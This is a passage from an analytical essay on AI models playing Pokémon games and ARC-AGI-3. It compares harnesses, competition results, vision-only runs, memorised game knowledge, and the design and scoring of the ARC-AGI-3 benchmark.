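A limitation of the harness also led to one of the better pieces of evidence for Gemini's own problem-solving. On Cycling Road, a slope constantly pushes the character south. The harness's delay between button presses made it impossible to get off two particular tiles, which a human player can escape by pressing the buttons quickly. Gemini got caught on one of them and spent four hours trying to walk out or use the usual means of escape before it came up with Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. *Gemini 2.5* argues that the solution cannot have come from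 the training data, because the situation never arises in normal play. The training data surely covered what Fly does, but Gemini had to work out for itself that the move would help here.

### Weaker harnesses and tools the model wrote

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhang dropped the hand-written helpers in his next games, starting with *Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made revision of *Pokémon Yellow*. Gemini instead got general tools for creating its own helper agents, running code and editing a notepad. It beat the Elite Four of *Yellow Legacy* on hard mode in August 2025, and finished *Pokémon Crystal* in November without losing a battle in the endgame.

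Gemini built pathfinders and battle advisers without being asked. In *Yellow Legacy*, it made between 18 and 20 attempts against each member of the Elite Four and beat the champion on the fourth try. It kept rewriting its battle adviser during these attempts, and at one point replaced a long chain of rules with a short one. In *Crystal*, it wrote out a table of switch positions to solve a puzzle in an underground passage, but the puzzle held it up for days because Gemini had skipped a conversation that contained the hint it needed.

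The tools could also cause problems. In August 2025, Gemini kept overshooting its target in a menu while trying to use Fly, so it deleted an old tool and wrote a new one to navigate the menu. It then called the new tool in a format the harness did not accept. It had also written itself a note to trust the tool's output, and it stayed stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

Around March 2026, Gemini finished *Blue* again, this time with a harness that people who followed both streams considered comparable to Claude's. Zhang had removed the minimap, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, and the data on which tiles were walkable. Claude still had an overlay that marked those tiles, but Gemini could write and run Python scripts to find its way.

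Whether such a script counts as help or as ability depends on what the test is for. A Python interpreter contains nothing about Pokémon, so the model has to notice that it needs a route, decide how to represent the cave, write the program and fix it when it fails. Solving the problem this way is much closer to what Chollet means by coping with situations the developers did not prepare for. A developer who supplies a pathfinder after watching the model get lost has solved that part of the problem for it.

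Finding the shortest path through a grid is a textbook programming exercise, and companies train their models heavily on programming. Running a pathfinding script also gives exact results that the model might not get by reasoning in words. So a win with self-written code is weak evidence that a model can navigate a cave by sight, and better evidence that it can turn an awkward problem into one it knows how to solve. Rewarding that skill seems fair in a test of general competence, as long as every model in the comparison gets the same interpreter.

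Navigation is also easier when the harness gives the script a complete grid of walls and floors, because the model then only has to run a standard algorithm on it. In the 2026 run, the harness no longer supplied this grid, so Gemini had to find the walls by looking at the screen or bumping into them.

Karten, Zhang and colleagues tried to automate the work Zhang had done by hand. Their agent starts with a screenshot, a text map of the nearby tiles and the buttons. At regular intervals, the same model checks recent play for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or making no progress towards a goal. It then edits the agent's instructions, helpers, code and notes without restarting the game. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best navigation programs at first found routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest ones, but the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there.

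### The PokéAgent Challenge

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that ran from July to December 2025, was an attempt to make results like these comparable. Karten and colleagues gave more than 100 teams the same rules and starting software. The competition had two tracks. One tests battles between two players, and the other tests how fast an agent can get through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*.

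The battles take place on a copy of Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator that covers only the game's fights. Each side chooses from about nine actions per turn without knowing the opponent's full team, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. The organisers published more than four million battle records reconstructed from human games and 18 million from games between programs. They also provided 30 specialised agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to whether its actions lead to wins. The general models received the battle state as text and could use a harness that looks several moves ahead.

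Specialised programs won easily, taking all 16 places in the final brackets for two sets of rules. Teams that had built on the organisers' trained agents took 13, and the other three went to another trained agent and to Foul Play, a program that searches through possible continuations of a battle. Foul Play won one bracket and a trained agent called PA-Agent won the other.

The time limit exaggerated the gap, because language models often ran out of time and lost, or switched to a cruder method to avoid running out. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time. In their tests of language models against one another, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an expected win rate of 91% against a random opponent from the group, GPT-5.2 had 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70%. All three used the same harness, so the difference comes from the models, or at least from how well each suits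 that harness.

In the *Emerald* track, an agent has to pass 15 milestones, ending with the defeat of the first gym leader. The game keeps running while the agent chooses its next action, so slow reasoning adds to its completion time. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Expert human speedrunner | about 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
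| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best team relying on a language model with a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Organisers' harness with Gemini 3 Flash | about 2 hours 24 minutes |

Heatz combined the two approaches. The team used a language model to divide the game into smaller goals and write a script for each one, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The networks reacted much faster than a language model can. The ranking changes when teams are compared by number of steps. Deepest, a team whose agent used a language model with tools, came fifth on time but needed only 649 steps, against 1,608 for Heatz.

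Karten and colleagues conclude that specialised methods outperform general models at Pokémon. The results support this, but they concern skill at a game that the specialised systems had been trained to play. Heatz's networks would need new training for another game. Gemini 3 Flash was not trained to play *Emerald*, as far as anyone outside Google knows, and still finished the route.

The organisers also ran frontier models in the programming harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These agents lost track of their progress in the game, although the same models succeeded in the organisers' own harness, which has a pathfinding program and separate helpers for battles, puzzles and checking goals. Frontier models called directly, without a harness, completed practically none of the route.

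A shared harness makes comparisons between models fairer, but the results still depend on which harness the organisers chose. For example, they found that access to a Pokémon wiki sometimes made play worse, because the agent applied advice for a different version of the game. They left the wiki out for every model, though a stronger model might have made better use of it.

Karten and colleagues also argue that battling measures something ordinary benchmarks miss. They compared the battle results of 16 models with their scores on 49 other tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical order. The highest correlation with any one test was 0.77. They call battling nearly orthogonal to the other tests, meaning almost unrelated, but an average of 0.45 is too high for that description. With only 16 models, the exact figures are uncertain.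 The data support the weaker conclusion that a model's results on standard tests are a poor guide to how well it battles.

### When model and harness change together

The PokéAgent results cover only the start of one game. For the widely reported 2025 playthroughs of full games, nobody ran the comparisons needed to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

| | Hershey's harness for Claude | Zhang's 2025 harness for Gemini |
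|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Three badges in about 35,000 steps | No run |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | No full run; a short test with a modified version | Finished *Blue* twice |

Let *P*(model, harness) stand for how far a model gets with a given harness. The lead that viewers saw in 2025 can be split like this:

*P*(Gemini, Zhang) − *P*(Claude, Hershey) = [*P*(Gemini, Zhang) − *P*(Claude, Zhang)] + [*P*(Claude, Zhang) − *P*(Claude, Hershey)]

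The left bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the right is the effect of changing the harness. Both contain *P*(Claude, Zhang), which is unknown because Claude was never run with Zhang's harness. Gemini's lead could therefore have come mostly from the model, mostly from the harness, or from a harness that happened to suit Gemini.

Zhang listed runs with Claude or o3 among his plans. But the people behind the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams each had free use of only one company's models, and a full game was expensive. There is some evidence for the other empty cell. *Research Notes* tested Claude, Gemini and o3, starting from a basic version of Hershey's harness, but the prompts kept changing along the way. Gemini's 2026 win is closer to the comparison needed, though it came almost a year later and used a harness that only resembled Claude's.

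It is also hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's in the GPT runs. GPT-5.1 finished *Crystal* in 108 hours, while Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours with Zhang's harness. No one knows how much of that fourfold difference would remain if the models swapped harnesses.

Comparisons within one company are more reliable. Zhang's *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race between the two models using the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half the turns. The biggest difference came in a lighthouse with holes in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the holes as dangerous, but after safer options failed it stepped into one and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of mistaken assumptions. Because the harness was the same, this is good evidence that the newer model was better at abandoning a wrong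 assumption, although it is only one game.

*Continual Harness* varies both the model and the harness. Karten, Zhang and colleagues gave three Gemini 3 models up to 24 hours each to pass 31 milestones in *Emerald*, ending with the third gym. With a minimal harness, the largest model, Pro, typically reached 98% of the milestones for $215. When Pro could build its own harness from scratch, it reached 100% for $130. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the minimal harness, but only 3% to 13% when it had to build and maintain its own.

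The value of a harness depends on the model, so subtracting a fixed number of points from Gemini's result would not make it comparable with Claude's. Flash-Lite, the weakest model, did worse when it was allowed to write its own tools, which suggests that using such tools well is itself an ability.

A Princeton senior thesis on the same benchmark, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), keeps the model fixed and compares five harnesses. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the harnesses the model built were at least as efficient as the expert-designed one for about the first 80% of the route. Harnesses carried over from an earlier game sped up the start by up to 20%, but did worse in the harder parts if the model could no longer change them.

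Pro reached 98% with a minimal harness, while PokéAgent found that frontier models make almost no progress without a harness. Much of the difference is probably due to what the minimal harness in *Continual Harness* still provides, which is a text map, drawn from the game's memory, that shows walls, people and objects near the character. Both of the paper's harnesses include this map, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributes. To measure that, a developer has to remove the map and let the model rely on the picture. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* this way, with a vision-only harness.

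## Pokémon FireRed played from screenshots alone

OpenAI's report of 29 July 2026 was the second of its kind. The first came on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and stated that the model had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* with a "minimal, vision-only harness". *FireRed* is a 2004 remake of *Pokémon Red* with the same region, much the same story and more detailed graphics. According to the caption of Anthropic's time-lapse video, which covers the whole game, Claude worked only from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Opus 4.7, which had finished *Red* a month earlier, still had an overlay that marked the walkable tiles.

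Anthropic published almost nothing else about the run. It didn't release the harness, define "minimal", or give the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a win on the first try would be better evidence of reliable play than one win in twenty, though luck alone wouldn't get a model through a game this long in either case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is more than 300 pages long, and its table of contents lists dozens of evaluations but no Pokémon game. Anthropic says earlier Claude models struggled with *FireRed* even with extra tools, but doesn't say which ones it tried or how far they got.

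OpenAI gives even less detail. Its post about ARC-AGI-3 mentions the *FireRed* win only in passing and names the channel that streamed it, GPT_Plays_Pokemon, but leaves out the step count, the cost and any description of the harness.

The missing code matters because developers use "vision-only" loosely. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger Qingze Hu examined nine open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon. Some developers said the model sees only the screen, but their harnesses also read the player's coordinates from the game's memory and added them to the prompt. One of these harnesses never sent the model the screenshot. Only one of the nine gave the model nothing but screenshots, and it stopped after 100 turns because it had no way to carry memory forward.

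Reports that an AI "beat Pokémon" can also describe a much easier task. In September 2026, Downing's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reported that Jev, which is not a language model, had finished the game in under a week. Jev picked from a list of choices, so it didn't have to work out from the picture what it could do next, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends.

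### A replication with public code

Hu wrote a harness of about 800 lines to test whether Anthropic's result would hold up outside the company. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot, enlarged but with nothing drawn on it, and the text of its own notes. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model summarised what had happened and the harness discarded the old screenshots. The harness had no pathfinder or critic, and saved games were never reloaded. In the prompt, Hu told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon and to trust only the screen and its notes. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of the game.

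Fable 5 had finished the game's first errand by turn 278. It reached Pewter City, the site of the first gym, at turn 1,381 and won the badge at turn 1,785, by which point the run had cost $65.40. When it reached Hu's limit of 2,000 turns, it was on the road to Mt. Moon and the total cost was $73.50. Early in the run, it bumped into a ledge, moved along it until it found a gap, and wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downwards. According to Hu, it never got stuck on a ledge again.

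This is good evidence that Fable 5 can play the opening hours of *FireRed* from the picture alone. On VideoGameBench, an earlier academic benchmark of play from screenshots, the best models had completed 0.48% of the games. Hu goes further and says finishing the game now depends only on budget. But Claude Opus 4.6 also moved quickly through most of *Red*, then spent months in Victory Road. Whether a later obstacle will stop a model can't be predicted from its pace before the first badge, so the evidence for the rest of the game is still Anthropic's video and the GPT stream.

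Hu's estimate of what a full game would cost is also unreliable. Hu bases it on a human playing time of 25 hours and the game's internal clock, which advanced only about 19 minutes in 2,000 turns. At that rate, a full game would take about 158,000 turns and cost $5,800, far more than the "tens of thousands of turns and low four figures" that Hu gives. In a later post, Hu says the same run covered about 10% of the story, which would imply 20,000 turns and $735 for a full game. The clock is a poor measure of progress in any case. Hu writes that the game never paused while the model was thinking, but the session lasted nearly seven hours, so the clock should have advanced much more than 19 minutes. The game probably did pause between turns, though this hardly affects the difficulty, since little happens in Pokémon until the player acts.

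### What the models already knew

While preparing the logs for publication, Hu discovered that Fable 5 had evidently learned from guides in training, although it had no access to them during the game. ThePrint wrote in its report on the win that the model had no access to guides.

At turn 78, just after picking Bulbasaur, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would take Charmander and challenge it to a battle. After that, it planned to go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219, so the name in the notes cannot have come from the screen. This holds even if the model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of how it makes decisions. The notes and reasoning also used the English names of towns and characters throughout, although the game was in Chinese.

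All this happened despite the instruction to ignore remembered knowledge. Hu argues that no prompt can remove such knowledge, because reading the screen depends on it. A model that ignored everything it knew about games wouldn't recognise a health bar. That is true, but any experienced player would bring knowledge of health bars to a new game, whereas knowing which shop has the parcel is useful only in this one.

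The earlier runs contain many examples of models knowing facts specific to one game. People who followed the streams partly attributed Gemini's early lead over Claude to its remembering that the way out of Cerulean City lies past a small tree on the east side. Later Claude models knew this too. They also recalled roughly where some dungeon exits were, where to get the moves that clear obstacles, and that a key they needed was on the fifth floor of Silph Co. The key's location was useful to know because Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in that building.

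The models seem to have remembered much less about how to solve individual puzzles. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, which nobody who knew the solution would do. This is likely because a fact like "the key is on the fifth floor" is easy to learn from text, whereas the solution to a boulder puzzle is a series of pushes that makes little sense without a picture and fails if the player starts from the wrong tile. So a model can learn most of the plan from walkthroughs, but it still has to work out much of the execution itself.

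Some of the clearest signs of memory are mistakes in which the model recalls something true of another version. *Gemini 2.5* describes one such mistake, a search for the TEA. The same belief would have saved time in *FireRed*, where the item exists. Opus 4.7's confusion over the blue roof of the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City has a similar cause, since Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones in later games. Every model at first made the same mistake in the coloured versions of *Red* and *Blue* that the AI streams used. When Hu tried a much smaller Alibaba model on *Pokémon Crystal*, it thought it was in Professor Oak's laboratory, where *Red* begins, although *Crystal* begins in a different region.

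Hu then changed the model to try to measure how much this knowledge helped. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes a run with a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using the same harness and the same copy of *FireRed*. Kimi K3's knowledge covered the outline of the plot, including the parcel, but not the map, so it had to find out by trial and error whether the laboratory was to the north or the south. After 1,999 actions it was halfway through Viridian Forest, which Fable 5 had reached by about turn 700.

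Hu takes this as a sign that memory of the map has a large effect, though the two models differ in many other ways. Kimi K3 also wasted several hundred actions after a single bad edit to its notes deleted the fact that it had already delivered the parcel. It walked back to Pallet Town to look for the start of the story. Eventually it noticed that it already owned two Pokémon and concluded that its notes must be wrong.

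Testing the same model on a different game gives mixed results. In *Crystal*, Fable 5 never got past Route 29, an early road, in 763 turns spread over several restarts. It understood that the ledges there were one-way and recorded each failed route, but couldn't find the way through. Hu attributes this to the model remembering *Crystal* less clearly, since its vision was the same. But *Crystal* was made for an older console with coarser graphics, and getting stuck on one road is weak evidence about the model's memory of a whole region.

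Fable 5 did better in *Pokémon Sapphire* than in *FireRed*. According to Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), it won the first badge at about turn 1,110 and was facing the second gym leader when the run ended. It again wrote down events long before they happened, such as the theft from a researcher that follows the first badge. It also wrongly recorded throughout that it was playing *Ruby*, the sister game with nearly the same story.

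### What a vision-only win establishes

Fable 5 won with screenshots alone. Nobody had labelled the doors, walls and trees for it, so it must have read the screen well enough to walk, fight and use menus. Such labels were a possible explanation for earlier Pokémon results. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could play about as well without screenshots as with them.

The win also shows that a model can keep pursuing one goal over a very long game. Some form of memory must have carried its progress forward, though neither company has described it. In Hu's runs, Fable 5 kept its own notes. The *FireRed* prompt listed what to record, such as the location, the objective and the team. For *Sapphire*, Hu deleted the list and told the model only that it would forget whatever it left out. The model then wrote longer notes that included plans for particular battles, a rough town map and a list of finished tasks.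 Hu credits the faster run partly to these notes and partly to removing advice to keep button sequences short.

A win in *FireRed* doesn't test discovery much because, as in the earlier Pokémon runs, a model that remembers the plot already knows what to aim for. Better vision would still help a model investigate an unknown game. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, since *FireRed* is equally famous whichever company trained the model, though OpenAI has published too little about that run to show what the model remembered.

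### A Pokémon game without a walkthrough

The obvious test is to give the model a Pokémon game that nobody has written a guide to. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* reports this test on *Pokémon Edición Team Rocket*, a Spanish fan-made game built on *FireRed* and released in January 2026. The player is a recruit of Team Rocket, the villains of the original. Hu used a Chinese translation and kept the limit of 2,000 turns.

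| Model and game | Turns | Cost | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, *FireRed* | 2,000 | $73.50 | One badge, on the road to Mt. Moon |
| Kimi K3, *FireRed* | 1,999 | $16.60 | Halfway through Viridian Forest |
| Fable 5, *Sapphire* | 2,000 | $93.87 | One badge, facing the second gym leader |
| Fable 5, *Team Rocket* | 2,000 | $113.44 | Middle of the first mission |

Hu estimates that a person would need 40 to 60 minutes to get as far as Fable 5 did in the fan-made game, and two and a half to three hours to match its *FireRed* run. In the fan-made game, the model produced 80% more output per run and described itself as "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in *FireRed*.

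The model still learned a good deal. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its Pokémon and won. It taught Surf to a Sentret, which no official game allows. It mainly had trouble finding its way. At turn 456 it stood in front of a building that it correctly thought looked like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. More than a thousand turns later, it got a task involving a cook in the Pokémon Center, wrote the task down and went back to the Team Rocket base. By the end of the run it was still guessing where the Center might be.

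The model saw and recognised the Pokémon Center but failed to keep a usable record of where it was. This suggests that memory was a bottleneck as well as turning pixels into a map, though Hu concludes that only the mapping was.

Hu also treats the difference between the two runs as a rough measure of how much memorised walkthroughs help. The difference is in the expected direction, but its size is unreliable because each game was run only once and, as Hu acknowledges, the fan-made game opens in a much harder maze than *FireRed* does. Parts of the fan-made game were also familiar to the model. It knew the rules of battle, and the player's base is a warehouse from the original *FireRed*, whose password doors it remembered. The run therefore tests the model on a new plot and mostly new places under known rules, and a model might do worse in a game where the rules are new as well.

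Fable 5's memory was so precise that Hu wondered whether Anthropic had trained it specially on Pokémon, since the company had showcased the game on its own stream. The *System Card* doesn't settle this, because it describes the training data only as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Hu suggests giving several companies' models a quiz on obscure details of *FireRed*. If they all did well, ordinary web text would be the most likely source of their knowledge. But a quiz measures what a model has read, so it could miss training through play, which might improve a model's navigation without teaching it any trivia.

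Hu has announced a cleaner test as the next experiment, which would use *FireRed* with the map rearranged. The graphics, rules and language would stay the same, but Viridian City might be to the south and the parcel might be in a different shop. The same model would play both versions several times with the same harness. If it did about as well in the rearranged game, its success in the original could not have depended much on remembering the map.

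A large drop would be harder to interpret, because facts the model remembered about the game would now be wrong. The model might fail because it could not explore, or because it kept walking north to a city that had moved, as Gemini kept looking for the TEA. A third version could distinguish between these causes by also replacing the names and artwork, so that little on the screen would remind the model of *FireRed*. If the model's performance recovered in that version, its memories of the original game had caused the drop. People who had never played a Pokémon game could try all three versions to check that the rearranged maps were not harder in themselves.

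## ARC-AGI-3: how it works and why models first scored below 1%

Fable 5 knew the rules of battle even in Hu's fan-made Pokémon game, but players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the rules of each game by playing it. The benchmark, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 handmade puzzle games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that people managed to finish every game, while the 0.26% is an average score that depends heavily on how few actions a player needs.

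### What the player sees

Every game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The seven possible kinds of action are five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell, and many games use only some of them. Nothing moves until the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly, unlike in the PokéAgent race. After each action the player gets the new grid, or several grids in a row if something slides across the screen. People see the grid as a coloured picture. According to OpenAI, models get it as text, along with the current level number.

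Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Models get a five-sentence prompt, which says that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and that their whole reply will be carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that human testers got the same information, including the list of available actions.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of a public game called ls20. The player carries a symbol through a maze and has to change its rotation and colour to match a target by touching certain markers. The player's energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. A newcomer has to work all this out from small changes on the screen, some of them far from the character. For example, stepping on a marker changes an icon on the other side of the display.

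### Rules for making the games

ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the work took eleven developers. They started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow to work with and wrote a simpler engine in Python.

The developers could assume only that players have what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of basic ideas about the world. Players may need to understand that objects persist and collide, that a shape can be symmetrical or lie inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys and flowers, or conventions such as green meaning "go". The titles are secret because they might reveal the goal, so each game is identified only by a four-character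 code.

Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check that the games differed from one another, the developers compared programs that solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This check would not detect a resemblance to an existing video game such as *Tetris*.

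Each game has several mechanics and at least six levels. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each, 183 in total. The first level is deliberately easy and serves as a wordless tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, which is meant to make them harder. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the developers considered a game a design failure if it only made one mechanic bigger or longer.

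Software then played each game at random to make sure that luck would not be enough to win. The limit for random play was one win in 10,000 attempts, although first levels could be easier. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

### Why the private games are different

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses the 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. It keeps the other 55 private for its prize competition, in which contestants submit their code and never see the games.

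Benchmark designers often make private test questions similar to the public ones so that developers know what to expect. ARC Prize came to see this as a weakness because it believes frontier models had learned its two earlier puzzle benchmarks from many similar tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it made the private games harder than the public ones for both people and AI, and gave them mostly different mechanics. It chose the public games to be clear and fun. ARC-AGI-3 also has more than four private or semi-private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

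Scores on the public games therefore don't reliably predict scores on the others. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the official test with the same harness. ARC Prize leaves public scores off its official leaderboard. To show that a high public score can mean little, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Because the private games are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are as fair and as new as ARC Prize intends. Nearly everything researchers have published about how models play comes from the 25 easier games.

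### How the score works

RHAE, or Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing any points. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An unfinished level scores 0. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For an agent that finishes the first *k* levels of a game with *n* levels, the game score is the smaller of

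(1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *k*·*S*ₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

and

(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*).

The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent finishes three levels of a five-level game. It takes as many actions as the human baseline on the first level, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third.

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
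|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | – | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | – | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.6875 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 11.25%. If the score counted only whether each level was finished, with the same weights, it would be 40%. If it included efficiency without squaring the ratio, it would be 18.3%. ARC Prize also uses five levels in its examples, but real games have at least six. In a six-level game, the same play would score 8%.

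ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a plain ratio is too generous to inefficient play. With a plain ratio, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. The weights reduce the value of the first levels, which a player can sometimes win by luck. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the score just because they take more actions. In the game vc33, for example, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five.

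Each level score is capped at 1.15 to limit the credit for shortcuts. Without the cap, an agent that finished a 20-action level in two actions would get 100 times the normal score for that level. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The extra credit can offset a lower score on another level. In the five-level game, an agent that scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%.

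The second formula limits the game score to the weighted share of levels finished. An agent that finished four of the five levels very efficiently would score 66.7%, rather than the 76.7% it would get without the limit. Only an agent that finishes the last level can score higher than 66.7%.

ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because testing one model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It argues that this hardly affects the scores, since a level finished at that pace would earn only 4%. That holds for the level itself, but a stopped agent also cannot play the later levels, so the cutoff could considerably lower the score of a model that is inefficient on only one level. Suppose an agent plays four levels of the five-level game at human efficiency but needs six times the human number of actions on level 3. It would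 score about 81% without the cutoff and 20% with it.

Published descriptions of RHAE differ because ARC Prize changed the rules three weeks after the launch. Originally, the baseline was the second-best tester's action count, and no level could score more than 100%. Since 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline has been the median action count and the limit has been 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation specifies the upper median among testers who completed the level, so if there are two middle counts, the higher one is the baseline.

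ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, so a baseline set by a very efficient player partly reflected luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on all but one level still could not score 100%.

The formula in the revised paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the paper's text and the documentation both give 115% as the maximum. Zeng and colleagues apply the limit after squaring, which is consistent with 115%.

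### What "humans score 100%" means

The 100% means that people without preparation can finish every game. ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person could attempt each game only once, for at most 30 minutes. A typical attempt took about seven minutes.

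A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of its roughly ten testers finished every level. Otherwise the developers revised it or left it out. The 100% human score therefore follows from ARC Prize's own rule. *momom2's shortform* compares this to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The comparison is too harsh if the claim is only that untrained people can solve these games, because the testing does establish that. But it is fair when ARC Prize sets 100% beside a model's 0.26%, since the typical tester did not score 100% either.

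In the results ARC Prize published for the public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In ka59, three of ten people finished all seven levels, two others reached the last two levels, and the remaining five finished one level or none. Even if everyone had played with perfect efficiency, the average score for ka59 would have been 44%.

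In a discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* on the technology forum Hacker News, one reader suggested measuring how well an ordinary person does by imagining an AI that copies the moves of a randomly chosen human tester in each game. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, because its post was about a model that scored 38.3%, but 48% is plausible given that 42% of attempts succeeded. momom2 had roughly estimated 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs. The average on the private games is probably lower, since they are harder for people too.

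The baseline for a level also comes only from people who completed it. On late levels, these are the stronger players, and there may be very few. Two testers finished the last level of bp35, so the slower one's action count sets the baseline for a level that makes up a fifth of that game.

### Objections to the metric

Critics on Hacker News objected most to combining completion and efficiency in one number. One wrote that a score of 5% could mean that a model solved a few puzzles well or all of them clumsily. The cutoff now rules out the most extreme cases, but the score is still ambiguous. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, a model could score about 0.5% by matching people on the first level of six games and failing everywhere else, or by finishing the first two levels of nearly every game with close to five times the human number of actions.

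François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied on the forum that the formula follows a standard measure from robot navigation, which also combines success with path length. ARC Prize's main argument for counting actions is that each one is a piece of experience and sometimes a risk. Another forum user gave the example of a surgeon who removes a tumour in one operation and a machine that needs ten, where most people would prefer the surgeon however quickly the machine worked.

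This is a good reason to count actions, but ARC Prize could still publish the share of levels finished next to the RHAE score, much as Zeng and colleagues report how many games their agents won.

momom2 adds that squaring makes the metric most informative for models that are already close to human performance. An agent that improves from four times the human action count to three times gains less than five percentage points on that level, while one that improves from twice the human count to the human count gains 75. The limits on level and game scores also hide most of the difference between a model that matches people and one that far surpasses them. When GPT-6 Astra reached that point in September, ARC Prize had to report its action counts separately to show how efficient it was.

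### The first scores

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores from the first version of the paper, which differ from those in the 20 April version.

| Model | First version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new scoring rules cannot account for all the changes in the scores. A more lenient baseline can only raise a run's score or leave it unchanged, but GPT-5.4's score fell. ARC Prize must have changed something else, perhaps by running the model again. The ranking means little with scores this low, because the results on one or two levels can change the order of the models.

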